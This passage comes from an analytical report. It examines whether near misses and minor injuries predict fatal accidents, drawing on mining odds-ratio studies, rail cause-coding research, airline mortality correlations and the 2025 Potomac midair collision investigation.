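These figures rise steadily, and the last, 2.69 with an interval of 2.09 to 3.44, is the strongest adjusted result in the study. But Yorio and Moore found the boundaries at 16 and 100 days by running many models and looking for places where the effect changed, then reported the effect in the same data. Boundaries chosen this way tend to make a pattern look sharper than it will in new data, and the researchers did not set aside any mines or years to check. They say openly that the evidence for the triangle becomes stronger "with some modest data manipulation".

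Lost days are also a doubtful measure of severity. Poplin and colleagues graded coal miners' injuries on a medical scale from minor to untreatable and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the grade and the days lost. A few strained backs can add up to more than 100 lost days. The total depends on both how many people were hurt and how long they stayed away, so the rising odds ratios may mostly reflect the number of injuries. When average days lost per incident replaced the total, which removed the effect of the number of injuries, the adjusted odds ratio for the top band fell to 1.64 and the lower bands were not significant.

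### Later and independent tests

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same agency. In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, a sample that overlaps with the first study's. They adjusted for hours but entered each kind of event separately. This time disabling injuries were not significant (odds ratio 1.13, interval 0.83 to 1.54), but lost-time injuries (1.02), reportable injuries (1.04) and near misses (1.03) were. Nobody seems to have published another mine-level replication between 2021 and 2026.

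Only near misses stayed significant in both studies after adjustment, and their effect is small. In the later sample, a mine had a fatal year about once in 430 years of operation. One more near miss would change that to about once in 420. Ten more would raise the odds by about a third, which starts to matter when comparing a mine that reports many roof falls with one that reports none.

Yorio and colleagues also tested whether deaths predicted later incidents. After a fatal year, the number of near misses that a mine reported rose by 67%, but its injuries did not rise significantly. Roofs are unlikely to weaken that much after a death, so the more likely explanation, which the researchers share, is that people report more once a colleague has died. Near-miss counts therefore depend partly on a mine's past deaths. In the first study, 69 mines had two or more fatal years, together almost a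 quarter of the total. Some of the predictive power of near misses may come from these mines, where an earlier death both prompted more reports and indicated a lasting danger.

The mining regulator in Queensland, Australia, draws a different conclusion from similar events. After a review of all deaths in the state's mines and quarries from 2000 to 2019, it adopted the rate of serious accidents as its measure of safety. It uses the rate of "high potential" incidents, those that could have had serious consequences, to measure reporting culture, according to a response published by the Queensland Parliament. The review also advised the industry to move away from lost-time injuries as a safety indicator, according to the trade publication Safety Solutions.

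Under-reporting affects the American figures too. Audits covered by the US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Accuracy and Completeness of Nonfatal Injury and Illness Reporting* suggest that mines fail to report 5 to 9% of cases. But in Illinois, researchers could match only 34% of 5,653 miners' compensation cases from 2001 to 2013 with federal reports, according to *Majority of mining-related injuries and illness in Illinois go unreported*, a university news article in UIC Today. Chronic illnesses were the most likely to be missing, and Yorio and Moore excluded illnesses, so their data are probably more complete than that. Still, if the more dangerous mines conceal more of their injuries, the true link between injuries and deaths is stronger than the models indicate.

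Poplin and colleagues provide the most independent check, although their study came first. They examined coal mines from 1996 to 2006 and adjusted for the number of employees and for whether a mine was underground. The count of all injuries did not predict a death in the following year (odds ratio 1.08, interval 0.95 to 1.23). Excluding minor injuries did not change this. Only the count of injuries graded serious or worse was a significant predictor. Its odds ratio was 2.02 for each doubling of the count plus one, such as going from no serious injury to one. This count appears to include some deaths, so the result may partly reflect deaths predicting later deaths.

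In their unadjusted figures, when a mine had a serious injury one year, a death followed the next year in 13 of 153 cases, or 8.5%, compared with 1.1% of the other cases. An inspector would have good reason to visit those mines. But using serious injuries as the warning would have missed 93% of the years in which a mine had a death, because 182 of those 195 years came after a year with no serious injury on record. The researchers read the reports on the 13 cases and found that the injury and the death happened in similar circumstances in six of them, including rock falling from the roof and heavy parts slipping during repairs.

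### Ranking mines and preventing deaths

An odds ratio describes an average relationship, so an inspector cannot use it alone to work out how many of the mines on a list will turn out to be dangerous. To test this directly, Morantz and colleagues built a forecasting model from about 300 candidate variables, including past injuries, violations and inspections. They then used it to rank mines for the last quarter of 2010, which they had kept out of the model.

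Ranking mines by the expected number of injuries almost always worked better than ranking them by the expected rate per hour, largely because it selects big mines. Inspectors who want to prevent as many injuries as possible should probably inspect those mines. But Morantz and colleagues warn that this could leave less protection for miners at small sites, who may face more danger per hour. As with Yorio and Moore's two columns, the choice depends on whether the aim is to find the most deaths or the most dangerous work.

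For deaths, the ranking by rate did worse than picking mines at random. Morantz and colleagues think this is probably a fluke, since only 34 mines had a death in that quarter. Yorio and Moore had the same problem with intervals shorter than a year. In monthly data, nearly all the counts were zero, and no kind of event predicted a death. The evidence therefore supports using a year's records, especially of grave injuries and roof falls, to decide which mines deserve attention, but not treating a bad month as a sign that a death is near.

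Moore and colleagues at NIOSH go further, writing that efforts to reduce near misses and milder injuries should be expected to reduce deaths "regardless of whether a common cause is shared", perhaps because such efforts improve a mine's safety culture. None of these studies tested this intervention claim. The models combine differences between mines with changes at the same mine over time, so a mine that is dangerous every year strengthens the correlation even if it never reduces its near misses or injuries. Lifting equipment, like the gloves at the roofing firm, might cut a mine's lost-time injuries by as much as a third and leave its trucks and conveyors as dangerous as before.

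Yorio and colleagues caution in their paper that prediction is not the same as causation, and that deaths could even become more likely if work on minor injuries displaces work on fatal risks. In an interview published by the trade magazine ISHN, Yorio said future research should look for common causes of minor injuries and deaths. To test whether reducing minor injuries prevents deaths, researchers would have to follow mines that cut their minor injuries and compare their later deaths with those at similar mines that did not.

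## Railways: do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

The mining studies related the number of minor events to later deaths but had little information on why the events happened. Railway researchers tested the common cause claim directly by reading reports on accidents and near misses, recording the causes of each event and comparing them. Many people in the industry take that claim for granted. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018), for example, states as fact that near misses "will have the same underlying causes as accidents".

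Wright's thesis is the most detailed test of whether near misses and accidents have the same causes. She complains that earlier researchers drew conclusions about causes without data on them. For example, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that the death rate in Finnish construction rose when building activity fell, and concluded that fatal accidents have different causes from lesser ones. But they had only accident counts, working hours and economic figures, so at most they had shown that the ratio between deaths and lesser accidents is unstable.

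Lozada-Larsen and Laughery (1987) compared 408 major and 6,435 minor injuries at a Shell site in Texas and reached the opposite conclusion. Workers had been doing much the same things before both kinds of injury. For instance, 29% of the major injuries and 28% of the minor ones happened while someone was assembling or dismantling equipment. Wright objects that this describes what people were doing but doesn't explain why things went wrong.

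### How Wright coded the events

Wright studied 240 events from one British train company, using three sources whose investigations differed greatly in depth. The first was Formal Inquiries, in which a panel from the company, the track owner and the unions questioned witnesses and heard experts. The second was reports on signals passed at danger, the railway term for a train passing a red signal. The driver's own manager usually interviewed the driver and wrote a brief report. The third was CIRAS, a confidential reporting system that ScotRail first tried in 1996. Drivers sent in a form or telephoned, and Wright then interviewed them.

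| Source | Death or injury | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Inquiries | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Investigations of signals passed at danger | 0 | 7 | 81 |
| Confidential reports | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Total | 17 | 25 | 198 |

The totals are not evidence for or against the ratio claim, even though they look like a pyramid. Wright searched a longer period for Formal Inquiries to find more serious events, and she set aside 361 confidential reports because they described continuing problems rather than single incidents. She also excluded events caused by the public, such as trespass or motorists' behaviour at level crossings. The reports often did not distinguish serious injuries from minor ones, so the first column combines all injuries with deaths and is not a sample of major accidents.

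For each event Wright drew a tree of what had led to what, and then assigned codes from a list of 21 causes in four groups:

- Technical causes concern equipment, whether it failed or worked as designed.
- Proximal causes are the actions and condition of the staff involved, such as a lapse of attention, a broken rule or fatigue.
- Intermediate causes include training, maintenance and communication between staff and their managers.
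- Distal causes lie further up the organisation, in its procedures, equipment design, staffing, objectives and culture.

One event could have several causes, and the same code could apply twice if, for example, two pieces of equipment failed. To check the coding, two people independently coded 14 of the events. They agreed on 29 codes and disagreed on 8, which is 78% agreement, not corrected for chance.

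Wright assigned 750 causes in total. Events with a death or injury had 4.6 causes on average and near misses had 2.9, but a panel that questions witnesses will find more causes than a manager with a short form. She therefore did not conclude that accidents have more causes. Instead she compared the share of each type of cause, such as whether lapses of attention made up the same percentage of the causes of injuries as of near misses.

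### Three differences out of 21

The shares for the four groups can be worked out from Wright's averages:

| Group of causes | Death or injury (78 causes) | Damage only (100 causes) | Near miss (572 causes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Proximal | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Distal | 24% | 27% | 25% |

None of the differences between columns was statistically significant, but Wright found significant differences for three of the 21 individual causes. Knowledge-based errors, in which someone misjudges a situation that no familiar rule covers, made up 10% of the causes behind deaths and injuries and 2% of those behind near misses. Training made up 8% and 0.7%, and procedures 17% and 7%. Since the other 18 causes showed no significant difference, she concluded that her results gave "qualified support" to the common cause claim.

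That conclusion overstates the similarity. The three exceptions account for about 35% of the causes behind deaths and injuries but only 10% of those behind near misses. A company that set its priorities from near misses alone would have ranked training near the bottom. Some of the other 18 causes were also too rare to show a difference. One never occurred, and another appeared only in a few near misses.

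The statistical threshold is another problem. Running many tests at the usual 5% level will produce some differences by chance, so Wright divided the 5% by the number of comparisons in each set. This is good practice when a researcher hopes to find a difference, but here finding no difference counted as support for the idea that near misses and accidents have the same causes, so a stricter threshold made support easier to find. At the usual 5% level, the shares of technical causes, intermediate causes and rule violations would also have differed significantly. Wright herself had criticised a study of blood transfusion errors by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) for using a very strict threshold.

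Wright's sample was also small for comparing causes. Suppose a cause makes up 5% of the causes behind near misses and 10% of those behind injuries. With 572 near-miss causes and 78 injury causes, a test at the strictest of her thresholds would miss this difference about three times in four. The real chance of missing it is probably higher, because the test treats each cause as a separate observation, but the 78 injury causes came from only 17 events.

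### What the investigators looked for

Wright hoped that comparing shares would remove the effect of unequal investigations. This would work if deeper inquiries found more causes of every kind in the same proportions. But she reports that managers investigating red-signal incidents usually stopped at human or technical causes and often did not discuss organisational ones. Formal Inquiries were meant to find underlying causes, so they would raise the share of causes involving training and procedures as well as the total number of causes.

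Formal Inquiries covered all events with a death or injury, 72% of those with damage and 6% of near misses. The share of procedures falls in the same order, from 17% to 12% to 7%, so nobody can tell from these figures whether it depends on the event's severity or the inquiry's depth. Wright considers both explanations. She thinks managers may have named training because it was high on the company's agenda, and procedures because a faulty procedure is easy to rewrite. Drivers who reported confidentially may not have realised that they had made knowledge-based errors.

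Wright pooled the 11 near misses that went to a Formal Inquiry with the other near misses. It would have been fairer to compare those 11 with the 35 more serious events investigated in the same way, though 11 events are too few to settle much. Finding out whether near misses and accidents have the same causes would take a larger sample of this kind, and Wright recommends that future researchers investigate serious events and near misses to the same depth.

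Drivers also had reasons to shape their accounts, because the company removed them from driving duties after passing three red signals. Wright reports that drivers commonly blamed poor brakes or slippery rails, or admitted to a momentary lapse of concentration in the hope that managers would not question their driving skills. These defences would increase the shares of technical causes and lapses of attention among near misses, and both shares were higher there than among deaths and injuries. The real causes may have been more alike than the coded causes, or the codes may have hidden differences that nobody investigated.

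A Finnish study that Wright reviews found a difference in the same direction as hers. Salminen and colleagues (1992) compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones. Organisational factors made up 11% of the causes of the fatal accidents and 7% of the causes of the others. The samples were again small, but the result is some reason to suspect that Wright's differences do not come entirely from the way her company investigated.

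*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compares the causes of near misses and accidents at a single British company. Tjerk van der Schaaf is a Dutch safety researcher who has long promoted near-miss reporting. The comparison closely resembles the thesis's, so counting it as independent confirmation would be unwise.

### Red signals in the Netherlands

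The two researchers later ran the test on Dutch railways. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) looked only at signals passed at danger (SPADs) and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

Restricting the test to one kind of event makes the comparison cleaner and follows Hale's advice to give each type of accident sequence its own pyramid. It also makes the causes more likely to match because, as with Wright's two drivers, the same lapse can lead to either outcome. The result supports studying trains that pass red signals as a way to prevent collisions. It provides no evidence that a railway can learn about collisions from staff slipping on platforms or trains overrunning stations.

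Comparing different kinds of event requires a common list of causes, which the Dutch authorities did not have. According to Dabekaussen, van der Schaaf and Wright (2007), the Railway Inspectorate's database was too detailed and too specific to each type of incident to be used for comparing causes across types. *The Development of PRISMA-Rail* (van der Schaaf and Wright, 2005) had offered a general list of root causes for the whole industry, so that analysts could see which causes were most common in a large collection of incidents.

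However, if one driver misses a red signal and another stops too far along a platform, both because their attention wandered, a general list gives the two events the same code. It omits the detail that distinguishes them, which an engineer would need to decide what to install. With categories as broad as "human error", which would cover most of what happens on a railway, almost any two sets of events will look alike.

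Research on serious accidents suggests that very different kinds of accident can share the same general causes. In a study that Wright cites, Williamson, Feyer and Cairns (1996) classified the causes of work deaths in Australia and could describe two thirds of the deaths, across all industries, with four combinations of factors. Salmon, Hulme and Walker similarly found a set of general factors that play a part in major accidents whatever the industry. If a train crash and an industrial explosion can share a list of causes, a shared list is weak evidence that a railway's near misses follow the same causal path as its crashes.

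### Networks of causes in aviation

One response is to look at how causes are connected instead of counting them. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) uses AcciMap to analyse 16 reports on serious near misses from the French civil aviation investigation bureau. AcciMap is a method that places each factor at a level of the system, from government and regulators down to the crew and their equipment, and uses lines to show which factors influenced which. The study maps both the factors that contributed to the danger and those that protected the aircraft.

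Both kinds of factor appeared in similar numbers and at similar levels, which the researchers took as support for the common cause claim. This support is indirect because all 16 events were near misses. The study compared what went wrong with what went right in the same events, not near misses with accidents. An earlier paper, *What went right?* (Thoroman, Goode and colleagues, 2019), analysed 16 serious aviation incidents and noted that the protective networks shared many properties with the networks that other researchers had found in accidents.

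Thoroman and colleagues also found evidence against the claim. The direction of the links between factors may distinguish near misses from accidents and from normal work. Thoroman's doctoral thesis, also called *What went right?* (2020), identifies interactions between factors as a key influence on whether a near miss stops short of an accident. Two events could therefore have the same list of causes but differ in how those causes interact. For example, a controller might act on a crew's warning in one case and not hear it in the other. Sixteen reports are too few to establish this pattern, but Wright's method could not have detected it because it counts causes separately.

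### Why collect near-miss reports?

Minor and major events can share causes even when the number of one doesn't predict the number of the other, as the example of the two warehouses with wet floors showed. Wright did not set out to test prediction, and she distrusts raw numbers of reports. She advises companies not to reward staff for reporting, because people may file duplicate or false reports, and the total may fall sharply once the rewards stop. She also opposes automatic immunity from discipline for people who report. If every witness to an event reports it for protection, the total reflects the number of witnesses.

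She argues that near-miss reports are useful because people can learn from them. She adopts three purposes from van der Schaaf: to understand how small failures develop, to monitor how often known ones occur, and to keep staff alert when accidents have become rare. Only the second depends on counting reports. A single report can reveal a failure nobody had thought of, whether or not it resembles the average accident.

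Wright had to discard 22% of the official investigations into red signals because they did not contain enough information to identify causes, compared with 4% of the incidents reported confidentially. Drivers talked more freely when they were not risking a third strike. She recommends also asking drivers how they or someone else brought the situation back under control, because a company can strengthen those defences as well as remove faults.

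Reporting systems alone will not supply all of this. Thoroman's *System thinking applied to near misses* reviewed 20 of them and found that all could identify factors close to the event, but the data they gathered limited how much they could explain. A driver, for example, knows what happened in the cab but may know little about why managers chose a timetable or cut a training course.

After a crash at Voorschoten, the Dutch Safety Board nevertheless urged the rail sector to put "much more effort" into recording and analysing accidents and near misses, according to NL Times' *Gov't focused more on keeping rail usable during work, not safety* (2024). The Board had found that track workers depended on error-prone spoken messages to know when they could cross a line in use. Reports from workers who had narrowly avoided a train because of a misheard message could have exposed that weakness, even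 if nobody counted how often it happened.

Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, found limited evidence that learning from near misses had improved safety in industries outside healthcare, although near-miss programmes were well established there. Woodier reviewed 108 articles on these industries and interviewed 35 people, mainly from aviation, shipping and rail. People often assumed the benefit because of the common cause claim. Wright had explained that the benefit is hard to measure because companies usually introduce several safety measures at once, nobody knows how long each takes to work, and the organisation changes in the meantime.

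## Airlines: more incidents, fewer deaths

American airlines offer a second test of the predictive claim, because they fly millions of times a year and the authorities record their accidents and incidents. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alexander Wang checked whether passengers faced a higher risk of death on airlines with more nonfatal events. Their article for the Flight Safety Foundation, *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), reports that the risk was slightly lower on those airlines. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from the mines.

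### Measuring the risk of death

Barnett and Wang define an airline's death risk as the probability that a passenger who picks one of its flights at random will die on it:

death risk per flight = full-loss equivalents ÷ number of flights

The full-loss equivalent of a flight is the proportion of its passengers who die. A crash without survivors counts as 1, a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2, and a flight on which nobody dies counts as 0. Suppose there are four fatal accidents in 10 million flights, and an average of 60% of the passengers die in each. The full-loss equivalents add up to 2.4, so the death risk is 2.4 in 10 million, or about 1 in 4.2 million.

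A simple count of fatal accidents would treat a crash that kills one passenger out of 300 the same as a crash that kills all 300, so it would not count the lives saved by fire-resistant cabins or a well-run evacuation. Deaths per hour of flying would make airlines with long flights look safer than they are, because most of the danger comes near take-off and landing. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) reports that only one of the 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jets from 1987 to 2006 began at cruising altitude.

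### Correlations with the wrong sign

The test covered major American carriers (those with annual revenue above $1 billion) from January 1990 to March 1996. Barnett and Wang correlated each carrier's rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures with its death risk. An "accident" in this table involves serious injury or substantial damage, and "serious accidents" exclude turbulence, minor accidents in flight and accidents at the gate or on the ramp.

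| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

If incidents predicted deaths, these numbers should be positive, and probably higher for the more severe events. In the mines, serious injuries predicted deaths better than minor ones did. Barnett presented the airline figures in *World Aviation Safety Data* (1997) and pointed out that removing the minor events made the indicator worse.

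Over the long term, reported events and death risk also moved in opposite directions. Barnett and Wang report that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights doubled at the major domestic airlines, while death risk per flight fell to a third. The death risk per reported event therefore fell to about a sixth, which is strong evidence against a stable ratio. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but this is less convincing for accidents, which are harder to overlook than incidents. According to Barnett, domestic jet accidents more than doubled over the same years, while accidents that killed more than half of the passengers fell by a factor of eight. These are counts, not rates, so growing traffic explains some of the rise, and the rate of these deadly accidents fell by even more than the count.

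Barnett suggests that nonfatal accidents may be a poor guide to an airline's death risk, one reason being that some of them reflect pilots' skill in preventing deaths. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots glided to an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with only minor injuries on board. The event counts as an accident, but it also showed how skilled pilots can save lives. If one airline's crews survive emergencies that would kill another's passengers, the first airline will have more nonfatal accidents and a lower death risk. As in the factory example, its emergencies have a lower severity potential.

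### Too few crashes to compare airlines

The four correlations are too weak to show that incidents make an airline safer, or even that incidents and safety are unrelated. Barnett and Wang don't state how many carriers they compared. With ten carriers, a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The strongest of the four, −0.34, would be significant only with at least 34 carriers, and the United States had far fewer airlines with revenue above $1 billion. With ten carriers, the 95% confidence interval around −0.34 would be about −0.80 to +0.37, so a moderate positive relationship would still be possible.

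The four negative signs are not separate findings, because serious accidents are a subset of accidents and all four rows calculate death risk from the same few fatal crashes.

Barnett's later figures illustrate how noisy such a test is. He compared yearly rates for American carriers from 1987 to 2006 and found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per departure and death risk. But the correlation between *fatal* accidents per departure and death risk was only 0.41, which is just short of significance with 20 years of data. A test that can't reliably detect a link between fatal accidents and deaths is unlikely to detect one between minor incidents and deaths.

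There may also have been little difference in safety between the airlines to predict. Barnett and Wang examined the country's seven large older airlines, and some that had closed, from 1987 to 1996. These airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights. USAir made 19% of the flights and had 53% of the full-loss equivalents. But if every airline were equally safe and accidents happened at random in proportion to flights, the unluckiest airline would do as badly as USAir about 11% of the time. Barnett and Wang therefore could not reject the hypothesis that all the airlines were equally safe.

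USAir's record in other years supports caution. Its death risk was about five times that of the other airlines in this decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. From 1997 to February 2000, no passengers died on USAir's domestic flights. American Airlines had one fatal domestic accident in that period, after having none from 1987 to 1996.

If the airlines really were equally safe, no indicator could rank them correctly. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove there was none. Suppose one airline averages one fatal accident per decade and another of the same size averages two. In about 39% of decades, the safer airline will have at least as many fatal accidents as the more dangerous one. The mining researchers had far more deaths to work with.

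A well-known case from the same period seems to contradict Barnett and Wang. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing everyone on board. Nine days earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had completed an analysis of low-cost airlines that included the sentence "ValuJet dominates the accident data", according to Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). The analysis covered ten carriers, and ValuJet had the worst accident rate among the new low-cost airlines, according to Aviation Week's *DOT Report Shows ValuJet Had Worst New-Entrant Accident Rate*.

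ValuJet was not among the major carriers in Barnett and Wang's test, so its crash doesn't conflict with their figures. The crash is also only one success for the predictive claim. If all ten airlines had been equally likely to have the next fatal crash, the one with the worst record would have had it one time in ten. The connection may have been more than luck, because investigators partly blamed ValuJet's poor oversight of its maintenance contractor, and the same weakness could have contributed to its earlier accidents. However, the new airlines as a group had one fatal accident in 3 million flights between 1987 and 1996. At the older airlines' rate, the chance of at least one in that many flights would have been better than even.

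### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet landing at Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US air accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found soon after the collision that radar had recorded thousands of earlier encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport.

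The agency first published the numbers in an urgent report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport* (2025). An airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile (1.85 km) horizontally and 400 feet (120 m) vertically of each other 15,214 times during 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they came within 1,500 feet (460 m) horizontally and 200 feet (60 m) vertically.

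The Washington Times (2025) described all 15,214 as "near collisions", but most of them were probably routine. Helicopters followed a charted route along the river, close to the paths of landing aircraft, and controllers regularly let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, a practice called visual separation. The radar counts don't show when pilots were using it. The FAA's much narrower definition of a near midair collision requires the aircraft to pass within 500 feet of each other or a crew member to report a collision hazard.

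The final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), compares what the various databases held. Converting its figures to yearly averages shows how much the count depends on the source:

| Source of the count near the airport | Period | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 2021–24 | about 4,700 |
| Radar, within 500 feet, two helicopter routes only | 2018–25 | about 67 |
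| Radar, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2021–24 | about 26 |
| Cockpit commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021–24 | about 20 |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | 2020–24 | about 18 |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | 2013–24 | about 8 |
| Voluntary reports by controllers | 2011–23 | about 2 |
| Confidential reports to the space agency NASA | 1988–2024 | about 1 |
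| The army's near-miss database | 2019–25 | 0 |

Military helicopters made 79% of the flights on the routes near the airport in the year before the collision, so the zero in the last row reflects the army's low reporting rate, not a lack of flights. An analyst with only the army's records would have concluded there was no problem.

The 85 very close encounters deserved more attention than the other 15,000, even though they barely affect the total. If, for illustration, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, then at 26 a year the airport could expect a collision about once every 38 years, an extraordinary risk for a single airport. At the same probability, all 15,214 encounters would be expected to produce about 15 collisions in just over three years, but there were none. A typical encounter must therefore have been far less likely to end in a collision.

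A general count of collision alarms would have been falsely reassuring about Washington National. Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft and commands the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks imminent. Between 2020 and 2025, pilots near the airport received these commands 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But to avoid false alarms, the system suppresses the commands when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The jet and the helicopter collided at about 278 feet, so dangerous encounters at that height would not have raised the airport's alarm rate.

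### Why the warnings went unused

The most useful warning came from air traffic controllers. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. They repeated the proposal in later years but did not recall being told why their superiors had not adopted it, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the NTSB's chairwoman that reproduces the report's analysis. The controllers also asked for warnings of collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for movements on the ground.

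The danger was visible in the route's design. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the permitted maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, the runway the jet was using. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew farther out over the river. In the 13 months up to the collision, about half of the helicopters on this stretch of the route exceeded the maximum altitude at least once. Close encounters here were therefore precursors of one specific accident, a collision on the approach to runway 33.

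Several organisations had data that could have supported the controllers' case:

- The FAA's automated risk system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the months after the collision. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and visual separation was allowed.
- The FAA used another radar database mainly to study the efficiency of air traffic. Nobody there had used it to track close encounters or helicopters that flew too high.
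- PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and its own flight data but could not see the radar data.
- The army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Its crews often didn't know when they had set off an alarm in an airliner.

Warnings on the night itself were of limited use because, like the gas alarms in the chemical plant example, they sounded too often to give people much reason to act. In the half hour before the collision, the tower's conflict alarm could be heard in the background of 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. A study that the NTSB cites estimated that 81 to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance. The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and took about six seconds to respond to the alarm that warned of the collision.

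In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It also blames the FAA for failing to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. In its detailed findings, the NTSB criticises the heavy reliance on visual separation. The jet's crew detected the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to collide.

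The case is good evidence that specific precursors can reveal a specific danger. It doesn't show that airports with more incidents of every kind have more crashes, or how well close encounters predict collisions. Measuring the latter would require equally detailed counts from airports that never had a collision. Comparing airports was difficult even after the accident. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones and that no standard definition existed.

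### When airlines learn from near misses

More near misses can lead to fewer accidents if people respond to them by removing the hazards. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley looked for this effect in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They used American airline data from 1990 to 2007 and a statistical model that compares each airline with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between airlines as an explanation. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

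In Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), Madsen says that people learn from a near miss only if it fits a category they already recognise and they know that events in this category have caused accidents before. An airline is therefore likely to miss a new kind of danger until somebody has an accident. Dillon and Tinsley's earlier research suggests that this is because people tend to see a near miss as a success, since nothing bad happened.

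The researchers cite a Southwest Airlines flight that landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots made a steep, fast approach. It had worked before, and each success had made it seem safer, but the runway was still rather short for a Boeing 737. This time the aircraft broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

Something similar happened in Washington. An army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported having an aircraft in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thinks the helicopter's instructor pilot had probably developed the same habit. Controllers had come to expect that a pilot who asked for visual separation could see the right aircraft. But failure to recognize the danger can't explain everything, because the controllers who wanted to move the route understood the danger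 and lacked the authority to move it. The regulator had that authority, but Madsen and colleagues studied only airlines.

This kind of learning could explain some of the negative correlations in Barnett and Wang's table, since both studies cover the early 1990s. Chance could explain them equally well. Barnett and Wang compared events and deaths over the same six years and did not check which came first, so their data can't show whether an airline learned from its incidents or was just lucky.

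The paper on learning also shows how hard it is to rank airports by their near misses. In one month, monitoring equipment at four American airports recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, but no taxiway collisions occurred.

| Airport | Near collisions | Encounters between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
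| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta has the most near collisions and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis has by far the highest rate after adjusting for exposure. Claims Journal reports that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but the published counts don't support this figure. Atlanta had 3.5 times as many near collisions as Minneapolis in total but 11% fewer per encounter. The researchers note that a high rate may mean an airport is more dangerous, or that its controllers are better at handling aircraft in tight spaces.

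### How aviation uses reports and flight data

Aviation's reporting systems, which some people now want to copy for AI, are designed mainly to find hazards, so they can be useful even if the number of reports doesn't predict accidents. The best-known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA and NASA set up in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA runs the system so that the regulator doesn't learn who reported, and a federal rule forbids the FAA from using the reports to punish people.

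According to NTSB investigators, specialists read each report to identify hazards and immediately alert the organisations concerned if a hazard is critical. Analysts then merge reports about the same event, remove identifying details and assign codes so that others can search for similar cases. Merging the reports also deals with Wright's worry that several witnesses may report one event.

In April 2024, for example, an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter while landing at Washington National, without warning from controllers, and suggested better separation between the two kinds of traffic. The system had received only 33 reports of such encounters near the airport since 1988. Radar records showed that this count was useless as a measure of frequency, but several reports described weaknesses that investigators later found in the accident, including helicopters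 above their permitted altitude and confusion around runway 33.

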